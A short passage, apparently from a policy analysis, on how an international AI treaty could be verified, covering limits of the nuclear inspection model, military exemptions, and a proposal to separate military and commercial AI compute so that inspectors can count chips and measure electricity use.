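The nuclear treaty offers little help with such access, because most of its inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers open only the facilities they choose. An AI treaty would have to start with the two leading powers, and national security framing makes that harder. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Neither the US nor China would let the other's inspectors into a data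 center that ran such operations. If both countries exempted their military computers, each could train a forbidden model on them.

Governments could reduce the problem by separating military and commercial AI work now. Military agencies could run their models in dedicated buildings with a fixed number of chips, too few for a large training run. Inspectors could count the chips going in and measure electricity use from outside, without seeing what the chips did. Commercial data centers would then hold no secrets that would keep inspectors out. Separation becomes more expensive each year, as armed forces and intelligence agencies come to depend on the same companies and servers as everyone else.
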